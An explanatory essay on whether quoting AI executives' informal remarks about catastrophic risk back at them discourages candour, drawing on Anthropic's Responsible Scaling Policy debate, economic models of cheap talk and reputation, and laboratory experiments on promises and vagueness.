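# Does Holding AI Executives to Informal Remarks Discourage Frank Talk About Catastrophic Risk?

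## What it means to hold an executive to a remark

The people who run the companies building advanced AI systems often talk about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that an AI system contributes to mass death, very large damage or a loss of human control. They do so in interviews, essays, posts, private conversations and testimony, such as that of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the US Senate in 2023. Some of these informal remarks are about how likely a disaster is, and others are about what the company would do if its systems became dangerous. When a company later acts differently from what was said, critics quote the remarks back, often as broken promises.

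A formal policy differs from an informal remark, at least in principle. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and Anthropic (2026) calls it "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks from AI systems". The text has changed many times since, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. The original idea was that a model with certain dangerous capabilities would need certain safeguards, and that training or release would wait until they were ready. An Anthropic employee's comments about the RSP over dinner are still informal remarks.

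### The dispute

The argument for leniency is that frank talk about danger requires thinking aloud about an unfamiliar technology, and executives who do that will get some things wrong. If critics treat every such remark as a broken promise, sensible executives will stop talking this way, or their companies' lawyers will stop them. The most worried executives may be the first to stop, since an executive who never mentions catastrophe gives critics nothing to quote.

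Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of the RSP's third version at Anthropic, has made the strongest first-hand version of this argument. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) he objects to an environment in which people are "afraid of making mistakes, afraid of admitting mistakes". He always expected the first RSP to be revised, and it frustrates him that many people see any loosening of it as dishonourable. He writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" design at the start if he had seen changes that way himself. During Anthropic's risk assessments, he also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that a model had not crossed certain capability lines, because the policy would require a pause or slowdown if staff declared that it had. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, lists the same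 incentive among the justifications for the new version and notes that it could give a misleading picture of the risk.

Karnofsky is an employee defending a change he pushed for, so his account calls for some caution. A bigger problem is that the pressure he felt came from a written rule with a serious consequence attached, so his experience doesn't show whether a quoted podcast remark puts similar pressure on anyone.

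The case for enforcement begins with what economists call cheap talk, which is statements that carry no penalty for the speaker, even if they prove false. Listeners have little reason to believe them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that public anger was what gave Anthropic's commitments force. On this view, an executive who cites the anger as a reason to stop making commitments is asking to be believed with nothing to enforce what they say. Mowshowitz adds that people made major life decisions based on what they understood the company to have said.

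The two sides are closer than the tone of the argument suggests. Mowshowitz says that essentially nobody wants Anthropic to pause just because it once said it would. He accepts that breaking a commitment can be the right decision, but thinks the company should still face consequences for it. Karnofsky doesn't want people to shrug off every revision either. They disagree about how severe the consequences should be, and about what a listener was entitled to believe in the first place.

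### Why outsiders depend on executives' words

Outsiders rely on interviews with executives because they mostly can't inspect the systems themselves. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that the companies held "substantial non-public information" about what their systems could do, how good the protective measures were and how serious the risks were (Computer Weekly, *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, 2024). They wrote that the companies had weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society, and that broad confidentiality agreements kept employees from disclosing it themselves. OpenAI replied that it engaged with governments and gave staff several ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. The law has changed a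 little since then. Mowshowitz notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both wrote the idea of a company safety framework into statute.

Outsiders can't always tell from public information whether a company has kept a promise. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments that companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then checked them against what 16 companies had published up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. On protecting model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. But a zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score the same as a company with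 no security, and for most of the commitments, companies had not promised to publish anything.

A company's intentions are harder to check than its models. Even with a complete audit of a model today, outsiders would not know what the chief executive will do next spring if a rival is three months ahead. To judge that, they have to rely on the company's record and what its leaders have said.

### Three standards and one remark

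Suppose a chief executive tells a podcast host, "We would stop training if our tests showed that the model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen." Two years later the tests show that it could, and the company keeps training. Has she done anything wrong?

Under a *truthfulness standard*, she answers only for whether she meant the remark and whether the company had that intention when she made it. Under an *explanation standard*, she may change course, but she must say so publicly and give reasons. Under a *pledge standard*, listeners treat the remark as a promise, so any departure is a breach, however good the reasons.

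| What happened | Truthfulness | Explanation | Pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| She meant it; tests showed X; the company carried on and said nothing | Met | Failed | Breached |
| She meant it; tests showed X; the company carried on and published its reasons | Met | Met | Breached |
| She never meant it; tests never showed X | Failed | Nothing to explain | No breach |

As the bottom row shows, an insincere speaker can satisfy the pledge standard for years, so long as the condition she named never comes up. The pledge standard is therefore not just a stricter version of the truthfulness standard. She does violate the truthfulness standard, but showing that requires evidence about her state of mind, which critics rarely have, whereas anyone can compare a quotation with a press release. This is probably part of why arguments about sincerity so often turn into arguments about promises.

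According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, promissory obligations are voluntary and owed only to the people promised. An executive's remark to a podcast audience fits that description badly, because it's unclear whom she promised or whether she chose to promise anyone. She did lead people to expect something, though, and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon deals with expectations created this way. As course notes from Pomona College, *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), present his view, promises are special because they give assurance, and the principle behind them requires the speaker to do what she promised. Other principles about expectations allow her to give a warning instead.

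That is close to the line between the pledge and explanation standards, and it suggests that the explanation standard should require an explanation while the listener can still act on it. An explanation on the day the model ships is of little use to an engineer who took a job because of the podcast remark. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing its change in advance but still wants it to face consequences, so for him a timely explanation reduces the blame without removing it.

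A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that a company has not committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". That is right under the pledge standard. Under the explanation standard, a policy still binds a company if the company must announce any change publicly and give its reasons.

Her sentence also doesn't say how long the stop would last, whether "we" includes the board, or who decides that the tests have shown X. The last question is hard to settle in practice. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic switched on a stricter tier of safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. With evidence this inconclusive, an executive and a critic could disagree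 in good faith about whether the condition had ever been met.

### An estimate is not a plan

"I think the chance is 10%" is a different kind of remark because it reports a belief. The speaker may be insincere, if she privately thinks the chance is 1% or 40%, or mistaken, if she has reasoned badly from the evidence. But she can't break her word, because the remark doesn't commit her to do anything. Even a mistake is hard to show, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% thinks there is a 90% chance it won't happen, so a decade without one doesn't refute her.

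Estimates are therefore held to the truthfulness standard rather than the pledge standard. Listeners can still reasonably ask an executive what she learned if her estimate of catastrophic risk drops from 10% to 2% shortly before her company's stock market listing.

Critics don't always distinguish estimates from plans. *Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, lists what executives said beside what they or their companies did, and groups inconsistent statements and broken promises under one heading. One entry pairs a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could cause large-scale destruction within one to three years with lobbying against the enforcement of safety standards in California. Another contrasts Altman's old warning of "lights out for all of us" with his later view that artificial general intelligence will "change the world much less than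 we think". Neither man broke a promise in these examples. The lobbying might show that Amodei didn't believe his own forecast, or only that he disliked the bill. Altman may have changed his mind. According to a further entry, Anthropic undertook not to advance the state of the art and then released a model it advertised as doing so. That entry concerns a plan, so a charge of breach at least makes sense, whether or not the record of who said what supports it.

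Executives can be insincere by overstating the risk of catastrophe as well as by understating it. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that it was commendable for chief executives to acknowledge the danger of extinction and that the fear predated their companies by decades. He conceded that they might sometimes exaggerate to hype a product. An executive who lowers an inflated estimate after criticism has become more accurate, and that should not count as a loss of candour.

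### What a chilling effect is

The term "chilling effect" comes from American free speech law. According to Middle Tennessee State University's account of the doctrine, the Supreme Court developed it in cases about suspected communists, including a 1964 decision that struck down loyalty oaths for public employees in Washington state. In *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer (1978) treated the idea systematically and connected it to uncertainty. A speaker who can't be sure where the legal line falls, or whether a court will judge her correctly, avoids even lawful speech that comes near it. Youn (2013), citing Schauer, stresses that the effect is indirect. For instance, a libel law aimed at falsehoods may lead an editor to drop a true story because proving it would cost too much.

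For executives and their critics, a chilling effect can be defined as the loss of legitimate speech because speakers fear a penalty, whether or not anyone aimed the penalty at that speech. An assurance an executive doesn't mean isn't legitimate speech, so accountability has worked if the prospect of criticism stops her from giving it. A chilling effect occurs when that prospect also stops her from saying something she sincerely believes.

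The legal doctrine of chilling effects concerns the state, but most of the penalties an AI executive faces for a stray remark are private, such as ridicule, angry employees or a hostile headline. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) contrasts theories based on fear of legal or privacy harm with one based on social conformity, which seems to fit these penalties better. The constitutional protection doesn't carry over to them, though, and a critic who quotes an executive is also exercising free speech.

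Norton (2025) writes in *Fear and Free Speech* that frightened speakers often express themselves less, or differently. Executives can do this in four ways. The first is *silence*, where the chief executive on the podcast stops discussing when she would halt training. The second is *vagueness*, where she says the company would "respond appropriately to concerning results", which no later conduct could contradict. The third is *scripted speech*, which may be precise, but counsel wrote it and she repeats it in every interview, so listeners learn the company's position and little about what she thinks. The fourth is a *move to private channels*, where she still says the original sentence, but only to investors, officials or friends. A few people still get the information, but if she later denies having said it, they will have trouble proving that she did.

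Fear of being quoted is only one possible cause of any of these. *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, a critical essay, tells readers to distrust the hedged statements that Anthropic and OpenAI have made about slowing down, and blames the hedging on deliberate lobbying. People can also hold back in private. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* recounts a dinner with an elected official at which guests, urged to speak their minds, said only that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. In reply, the official expressed worry about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. This is one anecdote from an advocate of plain speaking, and the guests seem to have feared sounding extreme more than being held to their words.

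### Evidence about words nobody said

Researchers can count the remarks that critics attacked, but not the ones executives decided against making, because those leave no record. They also can't observe what the same executive would have said if critics had been more forgiving. Executives who say they held back for fear of criticism usually have an interest in being believed.

American courts have had the same trouble. According to *Chill* (2026), an article in the *Texas Law Review*, the Supreme Court has never set out a test for how much chilling is enough to prove a violation. In *Laird v. Tatum*, plaintiffs complained that army surveillance of domestic groups had deterred speech, and the Court answered that a "subjective" chill was no substitute for a specific harm. Yet the Court later struck down a California rule requiring charities to disclose their donors, and the dissent objected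 that the challengers hadn't needed to show any actual burden.

Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. They can compare an executive's remarks before and after a public attack, counting how often she gives a number, names a condition or says what her company would do. Executives who were not attacked in the same months could serve as a rough control, since funding rounds, elections and new litigation also make people careful. Private documents that surface through lawsuits or leaks can show whether someone told colleagues something different from what she told the public, although a difference might reflect ordinary salesmanship. First-hand testimony such as Karnofsky's is useful when the witness names something specific that he would have done differently.

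In laboratory experiments, researchers know what each participant knew, so they can see what participants held back, but the stakes are small and the settings artificial. Studies of other professions involve real stakes, and sometimes a rule that changed on a known date. In either case, a drop in the number of remarks would be weak evidence that accountability discourages frank talk, because deterring empty assurances also reduces the count. Stronger evidence would be that sincere, well-informed speakers went quiet too.

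## What economic theory predicts when words carry penalties

Economists have studied for more than forty years how much a listener can learn from a speaker who knows more and wants something slightly different. Four of their models are relevant to executives who talk about catastrophic risk. Penalties make speech more informative in some of these models and uninformative in others, depending mostly on what triggers the penalty.

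### Talk that costs nothing

The standard model of cheap talk comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In it, a sender who knows some fact sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both.

Suppose the fact is the quality of a company's safeguards, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The chief executive knows the number and the regulator doesn't. The regulator wants to allow the company exactly as much freedom as its safeguards justify, so he would choose 0.4 if he knew the quality was 0.4. The chief executive wants a little more freedom than that. The extra amount is the bias, b. If b is 0.1, she would like him to choose 0.5 in this case.

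She can't simply tell him the number. If he believed her reports she would add 0.1 to each one, and once he had worked that out he would subtract it again, which would give her a reason to add more. A rough report can hold up, though. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour, the sender in effect reveals only which interval the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof and corrected them, but the theorem stands.)

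With a bias of 0.1, the executive can credibly say "low" or "high" but nothing more precise. "Low" covers 0 to 0.3, and "high" covers 0.3 to 1. The regulator responds to each message by choosing the middle of its interval, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". The dividing line is at 0.3 because an executive exactly on the line must be indifferent between the two messages, so the freedom she wants must lie halfway between the regulator's two choices. That halfway point is 0.4, which is what an executive at 0.3 wants.

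*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) restates the general rule for this case, that each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven intervals. With a bias of 0.25 or more, only one is possible, and the regulator learns nothing.

Language is least precise at the favourable end of the scale, even though nobody has threatened the executive. So a real executive who will say only that her company's safeguards are "strong" may be vague because listeners wouldn't believe anything more exact, rather than because she is afraid of critics. Anyone who cites vague talk as evidence of a chilling effect needs to rule out this explanation.

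Crawford and Sobel also found that, under some further assumptions, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals when they compare equilibria before the sender learns the facts. Speakers too lose something when nobody can believe them, so an executive has her own reason to want her words to count.

### Making lies expensive

Kartik keeps this set-up and adds a penalty for lying. The penalty might come from an audit that sometimes catches false reports, the work of falsifying figures, or a plain dislike of lying. In laboratory games people often reveal more than the cheap-talk model predicts, which fits the idea that lying carries a penalty. In his worked case, the penalty is k times the square of the gap between what the speaker claims and what is true, so it grows faster than the exaggeration does. A higher k raises the penalty for exaggerations of any size.

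Nearly every speaker ends up exaggerating, but listeners aren't systematically fooled. An executive whose safeguards deserve 0.4 might claim 0.5, and a regulator who expects this reads 0.5 as 0.4. She gains nothing by exaggerating and still incurs the penalty, but if she said 0.4, he would assume the true figure was lower. Kartik's real-world example is a brokerage analyst who inflates his recommendations of a company's stock when his firm has underwriting business with that company.

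Because the scale stops at 1, speakers near the top run out of higher claims to make. They all claim to be the best, and listeners can't fully separate them. Kartik derives a ceiling on how far up the scale a speaker can still reveal her exact position:

1 − (b/k)(1 − e^(−k/b))

The ceiling is about 0.37 when k equals b and about 0.90 when k is ten times b. As the penalty for lying becomes very large, exaggeration shrinks towards zero and almost everyone ends up close to the truth. Even small penalties can help. With a bias of 0.3, cheap talk conveys nothing, but in the equilibria Kartik studies, any k above 0.05 makes the messages informative.

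In Kartik's model, a bigger penalty is always better and nobody stays quiet out of fear, because honest speakers are never penalized. The penalty works like a truthfulness standard that critics enforce without error. A pledge standard is different, because an executive can describe a plan sincerely and still be penalized when the company departs from it.

Kartik also considers what happens if speakers can stay silent or speak vaguely for free. In the equilibria he constructs, listeners assume the worst. They treat silence as an admission of the lowest quality, and they treat "somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9" as 0.4, so a speaker gains nothing by holding back. (There is also an equilibrium in which everyone withholds and listeners ignore every message, but standard refinements of the theory rule it out.)

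This last result probably doesn't carry over to AI executives. It depends on listeners who know that the executive has an estimate and who hold it against her when she won't give it. Critics who work from quotations do nearly the opposite, since they can only quote people who spoke. If executives risk criticism only when they speak, they lack part of the reason Kartik's speakers have to keep talking.

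### When a true statement costs reputation

Both of these models assume that the listener knows what the speaker wants. Often the listener doesn't know, so each remark is also evidence about the person making it. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) starts with a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her later advice on other subjects. If she cares enough about that advice being heeded, she recommends affirmative action against her own judgement. But then the policy maker can't trust the recommendation even when a social scientist means it.

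The formal version has two rounds. In each one, a decision maker needs to know whether the state of the world is 0 or 1, and the two are equally likely. An adviser has a signal that is right more often than not. She is either "good" and wants what the decision maker wants, or "bad" and always pushes for 1. He hears her message, acts, sees the truth, and revises his opinion of her before a second round on a new question. The only penalty she can face is losing influence in that second round.

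A bad adviser announces 1 more often than a good one, so announcing 1 always damages an adviser's reputation, even when she turns out to be right. In one case Morris describes, the signal is right three times in four and the bad adviser always announces 1. Suppose the decision maker initially thinks the adviser is equally likely to be good or bad, and good advisers report honestly. If she announces 1, the probability that she is good falls from 50% to 43% if she is right and to 20% if she is wrong. If she announces 0, he concludes that she is certainly good, whether or not she was right.

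In the second round, a fully trusted adviser who announces 1 raises the decision maker's confidence that the state is 1 from 50% to 75%, while an adviser he trusts at 43% raises it only to 57%. A good adviser who has seen a 1 in the first round is therefore tempted to say 0, purely so that the decision maker will listen to her in the second.

If good advisers give in to this often enough, the listener learns little from hearing 0. Morris shows that when the second round matters enough relative to the first, advisers convey no information in the first. In this model, good advisers then cannot set themselves apart from bad ones, although one might expect that caring more about their reputations would make this easier.

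Morris also finds that concern for reputation can help listeners, by making bad advisers moderate their advice (the discipline effect) and by helping listeners tell good advisers from bad ones (the sorting effect). But it can also harm them, because information is lost when good advisers shade the truth (the political correctness effect). Any of the three effects can dominate. If the current question matters more to the decision maker than later ones, good advisers can be honest despite the risk to their reputation, and concern for reputation only helps.

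Few questions matter more than catastrophic risk, but an executive decides how frank to be one remark at a time. Very little may depend on one podcast answer, while her standing with regulators and staff affects everything she wants to do for years. Morris finds that in roughly this situation, what the speaker says conveys no information.

Which remarks damage a speaker's credibility depends on what listeners suspect. If they think executives play down danger to avoid regulation, an executive who says the risk is low will lose credibility even when she has good grounds for saying it. Saying the risk is high does the damage when listeners think executives exaggerate danger to advertise how powerful their products are, which Krueger conceded might sometimes happen. Real audiences suspect both. Morris considers an adviser who might be biased in either direction and finds that the adviser can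 still be honest if only two messages are possible. On a finer scale, he says, messages would cluster in the middle. A moderate estimate of catastrophic risk might therefore be honest, or the speaker might have chosen it to arouse the least suspicion.

His result also depends on the adviser's information being "soft", meaning that she can't prove afterwards what she knew. If she could, concern for her reputation would be enough to keep her honest. An executive's feeling that the chance of catastrophe is 10% is soft information, while the result of a dangerous-capability test is much easier to prove. Under the model, critics therefore have more reason to press an executive on the test than on the feeling.

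Plenty of people say things that hurt their standing. Chen and Ishida (2014), in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, point out that apparently politically incorrect remarks often come from professionals and experts, so a theory in which everyone makes their remarks safer can't be complete.

### Judging the choice or judging the result

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, studies an expert who wants to seem competent, whereas Morris's adviser wants to seem unbiased. Prat asks whether an employer should observe the expert's actions or only the results.

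His example again has two equally likely states, 0 and 1, and the expert must choose the action that matches the state. Half of the experts are good. A good expert always recognises state 1 but can only guess when the state is 0. A bad expert guesses every time. Experts don't know which kind they are, and they care only about the employer's opinion of their ability.

Suppose the employer sees only whether the expert succeeds or fails. The expert then does best by following her own signal, because that gives her the best chance of success. She is right 5/8 of the time. Success raises the employer's belief that she is good from 50% to 60%, and failure lowers it to about 33%.

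Now suppose the employer also sees which action she chose. If experts still followed their signals, he would draw these conclusions:

| Expert's choice | True state | Probability that the expert is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Choosing 1 looks at least as good as choosing 0 in either state, and much better when the state is 1, so an expert whose signal points to 0 will choose 1 anyway. Watching more closely therefore leaves the employer worse off, because experts no longer act honestly and are right only half the time, and he can't tell good ones from bad.

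This happens only when one signal is much better news about the expert's ability than the other. If good experts misread state 0 at most a quarter of the time, rather than half, they go back to following their signals, and the employer gains from seeing their choices. Prat also shows that observing results discourages conformity. An expert who ignores her own signal is more likely to fail, and that deters her only if someone will see the failure. An employer who is more likely to observe results can therefore safely observe more of the expert's choices.

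Prat cites possible support from Josef Lakonishok and colleagues, who found that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds even though professional investors monitored the pension funds more closely. This result fits the theory, but other differences between the funds could also explain it.

If a remark about risk corresponds to the expert's choice, catastrophic risk looks like a bad case, because the public hears the remark at once but may never see a result that shows whether it was wise. An executive who wants to seem capable then has good reason to say whatever capable executives are expected to say.

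Prat's remedy, to have the employer commit not to watch the employee, suits private deliberation better than public speech. He quotes the US Supreme Court, which wrote in *US v. Nixon* (1974) that people who expect their remarks to be made public "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". Economists later studied a real case using the Federal Reserve's meeting transcripts. But an executive's public remark can inform people only if they hear it. Critics can instead put more weight on results that arrive soon, such as whether a dated forecast about capabilities came true or whether the company ran the tests it described, and less on whether a remark sounded suitably serious.

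### How large should the penalty be?

Most of the arguments start when an executive announces a plan and the company later departs from it. None of the four models deals directly with that case.

Suppose being believed is worth 10 units to a speaker, counting the recruits, goodwill and patience from regulators it brings. Speakers who are sincere when they announce a plan depart from it 30% of the time because circumstances change. Insincere speakers depart 90% of the time, and in the other 10% the condition they named never comes up or keeping to the plan happens to suit them. Critics can see departures but can't tell who was sincere, so they apply the pledge standard and penalise every departure.

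Suppose an announcement is worth 10 to the speaker, and the chance of being penalized for it is 0.3 for a sincere speaker and 0.9 for an insincere one. With no penalty, both make the announcement, so listeners can't use it to tell them apart. With a penalty of 20, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 20 = 6 for a sincere speaker and 0.9 × 20 = 18 for an insincere one. Only sincere speakers gain by making the announcement, so listeners can believe it. With a penalty of 40, the expected penalties are 12 and 36. Both are more than 10, so everybody stays silent.

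A penalty keeps insincere speakers quiet if 0.9 times it exceeds 10, so it must be above 11.1. Sincere speakers keep talking if 0.3 times the penalty is below 10, so it must be below 33.3. Between those limits, only sincere speakers make announcements. A penalty slightly below 11.1 would still deter some insincere speakers, because a remark that listeners half believe is worth less than 10. The upper limit is firm, because above it even an executive whom everyone believes would do better to say nothing, which is a chilling effect in the sense defined earlier.

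Within the range, critics still penalise sincere speakers in 30% of cases, including some where departing from what they had said was the right decision. The penalty is hard on those speakers, but without the risk of it, nobody would have had a reason to believe them. For this reason, Mowshowitz's position that a company can be right to break a commitment and should still face consequences makes sense.

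Penalties make less sense when circumstances change quickly. Suppose sincere speakers depart from their plans 80% of the time because the technology and the competition keep overturning their assumptions. The upper limit is now 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5, and the informative range shrinks to between 11.1 and 12.5. A penalty of 20, which worked well before, now amounts to an expected 16 for a sincere speaker, which silences her. Critics would need to set the penalty more precisely than any crowd of journalists, employees and rivals could manage. Speakers are no less honest than before, but a departure is no longer good evidence of insincerity, because sincere and insincere speakers now depart at almost the same rate.

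Karnofsky said he always expected the first RSP to be revised, which suggests that AI companies may be closer to 80% than to 30%, at least for detailed multi-year plans.

### What explanations change

The explanation standard can widen the range again. If, under the original figures, critics excuse two thirds of sincere departures because the speaker gave good reasons, and excuse no insincere ones, they penalise a sincere speaker 10% of the time instead of 30%. The upper limit then rises from 33.3 to 100, while the lower limit stays at 11.1. The upper limit also rises in the fast-changing case, from 12.5 to 37.5.

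All of this depends on critics being able to tell good explanations from bad ones. Suppose insincere speakers explain themselves just as well, so that critics excuse two thirds of everyone's departures. Critics then penalise sincere speakers 10% of the time and insincere speakers 30% of the time, and the range of penalties that deters only insincere speakers triples at both ends, to between 33.3 and 100. Critics would have to triple the penalty to get the same effect as before. If they left it at 20, the expected penalty would fall to 2 for sincere speakers and 6 for insincere ones, and everyone would make the announcement again.

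| Case | Sincere speakers penalised | Insincere speakers penalised | Informative range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 30% | 90% | 11.1 to 33.3 |
| Fast change | 80% | 90% | 11.1 to 12.5 |
| Original figures; critics excuse two thirds of sincere departures | 10% | 90% | 11.1 to 100 |
| Fast change; critics excuse two thirds of sincere departures | 27% | 90% | 11.1 to 37.5 |
| Original figures; critics excuse two thirds of all departures | 10% | 30% | 33.3 to 100 |

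An explanation for changing course helps to the extent that an insincere executive would struggle to give it. A reason is harder to fake if the executive named it in advance as grounds for the change, or if outsiders can check the evidence for it. Any executive, sincere or not, can say "the competitive landscape has evolved," so that explanation helps little.

Conditions in the original remark work in a similar way. Sincere speakers depart less often from "we would stop unless a rival was within three months of us" than from "we would stop", and an executive who adds the condition isn't necessarily being evasive. But neither sincere nor insincere speakers can depart from "we would respond appropriately", so no penalty can apply and the remark is cheap talk again.

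The same arithmetic applies to the truthfulness standard. Suppose leaked documents expose 20% of insincere speakers, and critics wrongly call 2% of sincere ones liars. The informative range of penalties then runs from 50 to 500. This leaves critics a lot of room for error, but because they catch so few insincere speakers, the penalty must be much heavier to have any effect, and a week of bad press may not be enough.

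### What the models leave out

All four models leave out the possibility that listeners punish a warning because they dislike it. Morris's decision maker thinks less of an adviser because her message is evidence of bias, which is a reasonable inference. An investor who is angry at an executive for mentioning extinction at all may not be inferring anything. Suppose this anger lowers every speaker's payoff by 5, whatever she does later. Being believed is then worth only 5, and with the original figures, the range of penalties that keeps warnings informative falls to between 5.6 and 16.7. A penalty of 20 for departures would now silence sincere speakers who would have spoken before. If the anger lowered payoffs by more than 10, they would stay silent even with no penalty for departures, and it would be a mistake to blame their silence on people who quote old remarks.

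The models also include only one listener. An executive on a podcast is talking to investors, regulators, her own engineers and rival companies at once, and a promise to stop training may reassure the regulators while alarming the investors. Each group can impose its own penalty and has little reason to consider the others' penalties. If all four impose a moderate penalty of 10 for a broken plan, the total is 40, which is enough to silence everyone in the original example.

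Finally, the invented example assumes that being believed is worth the same to every speaker. Insincere speakers may well gain more from it, for instance if they are trying to recruit people who would refuse to join a company with no intention of stopping. Suppose being believed is worth 40 to them and still 10 to sincere speakers. Critics now need a penalty above 44.4 to deter insincere speakers, but any penalty above 33.3 silences sincere ones, so no penalty deters only the insincere. If critics raised the penalty from 30 to 40, the sincere speakers would stop talking and the insincere ones would continue, at least until listeners noticed that only insincere speakers were left.

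## Laboratory experiments on promises, vagueness and accountability

In the cheap-talk model, nobody has a reason to keep a promise that others can't enforce. In laboratory games, many people keep such promises anyway. If conscience is part of the reason, critics may need smaller penalties than the invented figures suggest, and they run less risk of silencing sincere speakers.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

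Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, ran 15 one-hour sessions at the University of California, Santa Barbara, where participants earned about $16 each. They paired people anonymously as A and B. A could end the game, which gave each player $5, or trust B. If A chose to trust B, B could keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gave B $10 whatever the result, and gave A $12 unless the die came up 1. An A who got nothing couldn't tell whether B had kept the $14 or rolled a 1.

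A selfish B would never roll, whatever he had said beforehand. Without messages, 44% of Bs chose to roll. When Bs could first send A a written note, 67% did, and the share of pairs in which A trusted and B rolled rose from 20% to 50%. Letting A write to B instead made no significant difference, so B's own words seem to matter more than contact between the two.

Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which ending the game gave each player $7. Across both versions, 79% of the Bs who promised to roll chose to do so, against 33% of those who made no promise. This gap may overstate the effect of promising, because people who already meant to roll may have been more willing to promise. The rise from 44% to 67% avoids this problem because the researchers decided which sessions had messages.

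*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a rerun that used a double-blind procedure in case the Bs had been worried about what the experimenters would think of them. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

Charness and Dufwenberg's own explanation is that a promise raises A's expectations and B would feel guilty about disappointing them. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the effect of the promise from that of the expectation. He had 192 students in Jena, Germany, play eight rounds, with a new partner each time. The partners chatted, and most promised to roll if they got the chance. The computer then picked one of them to decide whether to roll, and half the time it gave that person a different partner, who didn't know about the switch. The decider could read the new partner's earlier chat and see whether the other person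 in it had promised to roll.

Deciders rolled 73% of the time for a partner they had made a promise to. They rolled 54% of the time for a new partner who had received a promise from someone else, about the same as for a new partner who had received no promise (52%). Yet deciders thought that partners who had received a promise expected about as much from them whoever had made it. Ismayilov notes that researchers still disagree about whether expectations explain promise-keeping.

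If Vanberg's result carries over to companies, a chief executive's successor or board may feel little obligation to keep a promise that she made and they did not. The result also gives listeners a reason to want executives to speak for themselves, since an executive may feel less bound by a sentence that lawyers wrote for her.

But both studies counted any statement of intent as a promise, so "I'll roll" and "I promise to roll" went into the same category. The results therefore can't show whether people treat a stated plan as less binding than an explicit pledge, which is much of what Anthropic's critics and defenders disagree about.

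### Vagueness in place of lies

Most people dislike lying, though many will do it for a modest reward. In *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010) tested whether people would rather be vague than lie. They recruited 96 participants at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, mostly economics or business students, who earned €13.55 on average.

In each of 21 rounds, a leader and then a follower decided whether to contribute to a joint project. The project was equally likely to be worthless, middling or excellent, and only the leader knew which. With a middling project, both got 90 points if both contributed and 40 if neither did, but a follower who let the leader contribute alone got 100. A follower who knew the project was middling therefore had no selfish reason to contribute, which gave the leader a reason to hide its quality.

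One group of leaders had to name a single value for the project. Another group could also name several values or leave the message blank. (A third group sent no messages.) When the project was middling, leaders sent these messages:

| Message | Only exact messages allowed | Vague messages also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact and true | 28% | 28% |
| Exact and false | 72% | 32% |
| Vague or blank | not available | 40% |

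Leaders who could be vague told fewer exact lies, and the share of exact truths stayed the same. An executive who says "we would respond appropriately" might therefore have given a precise but false answer if she had been unable to be vague. Her vagueness does not necessarily mean that fear of critics kept her from answering frankly.

The experiment can't rule out a chilling effect, though, because nobody penalised leaders for honest statements that later looked bad. The lies were also fairly benign. A leader who exaggerated a middling project and contributed to it often got both players a better result than if neither had contributed, whereas an executive who plays down a danger may harm her listeners. The sample was small too, with 32 people in each version, in only four statistically independent groups.

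### How listeners read vague statements

Leaders with an excellent project usually said it was excellent, so a vague message meant the project probably wasn't. The followers don't seem to have made this inference. When the leader had contributed, they contributed 71% of the time after "middling or excellent", 79% after a blank message and 87% after "excellent", and these differences were not statistically significant.

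Followers who could receive vague messages also contributed 74% of the time after the leader admitted that the project was middling, compared with 33% in the group that allowed only exact messages. They seem to have watched what the leader did and largely ignored what she said. Serra-Garcia and colleagues suggest that they may have paid less attention to messages because there were more possible ones. If listeners to AI executives react similarly, a lot of vague talk could make them pay less attention to the occasional precise statement.

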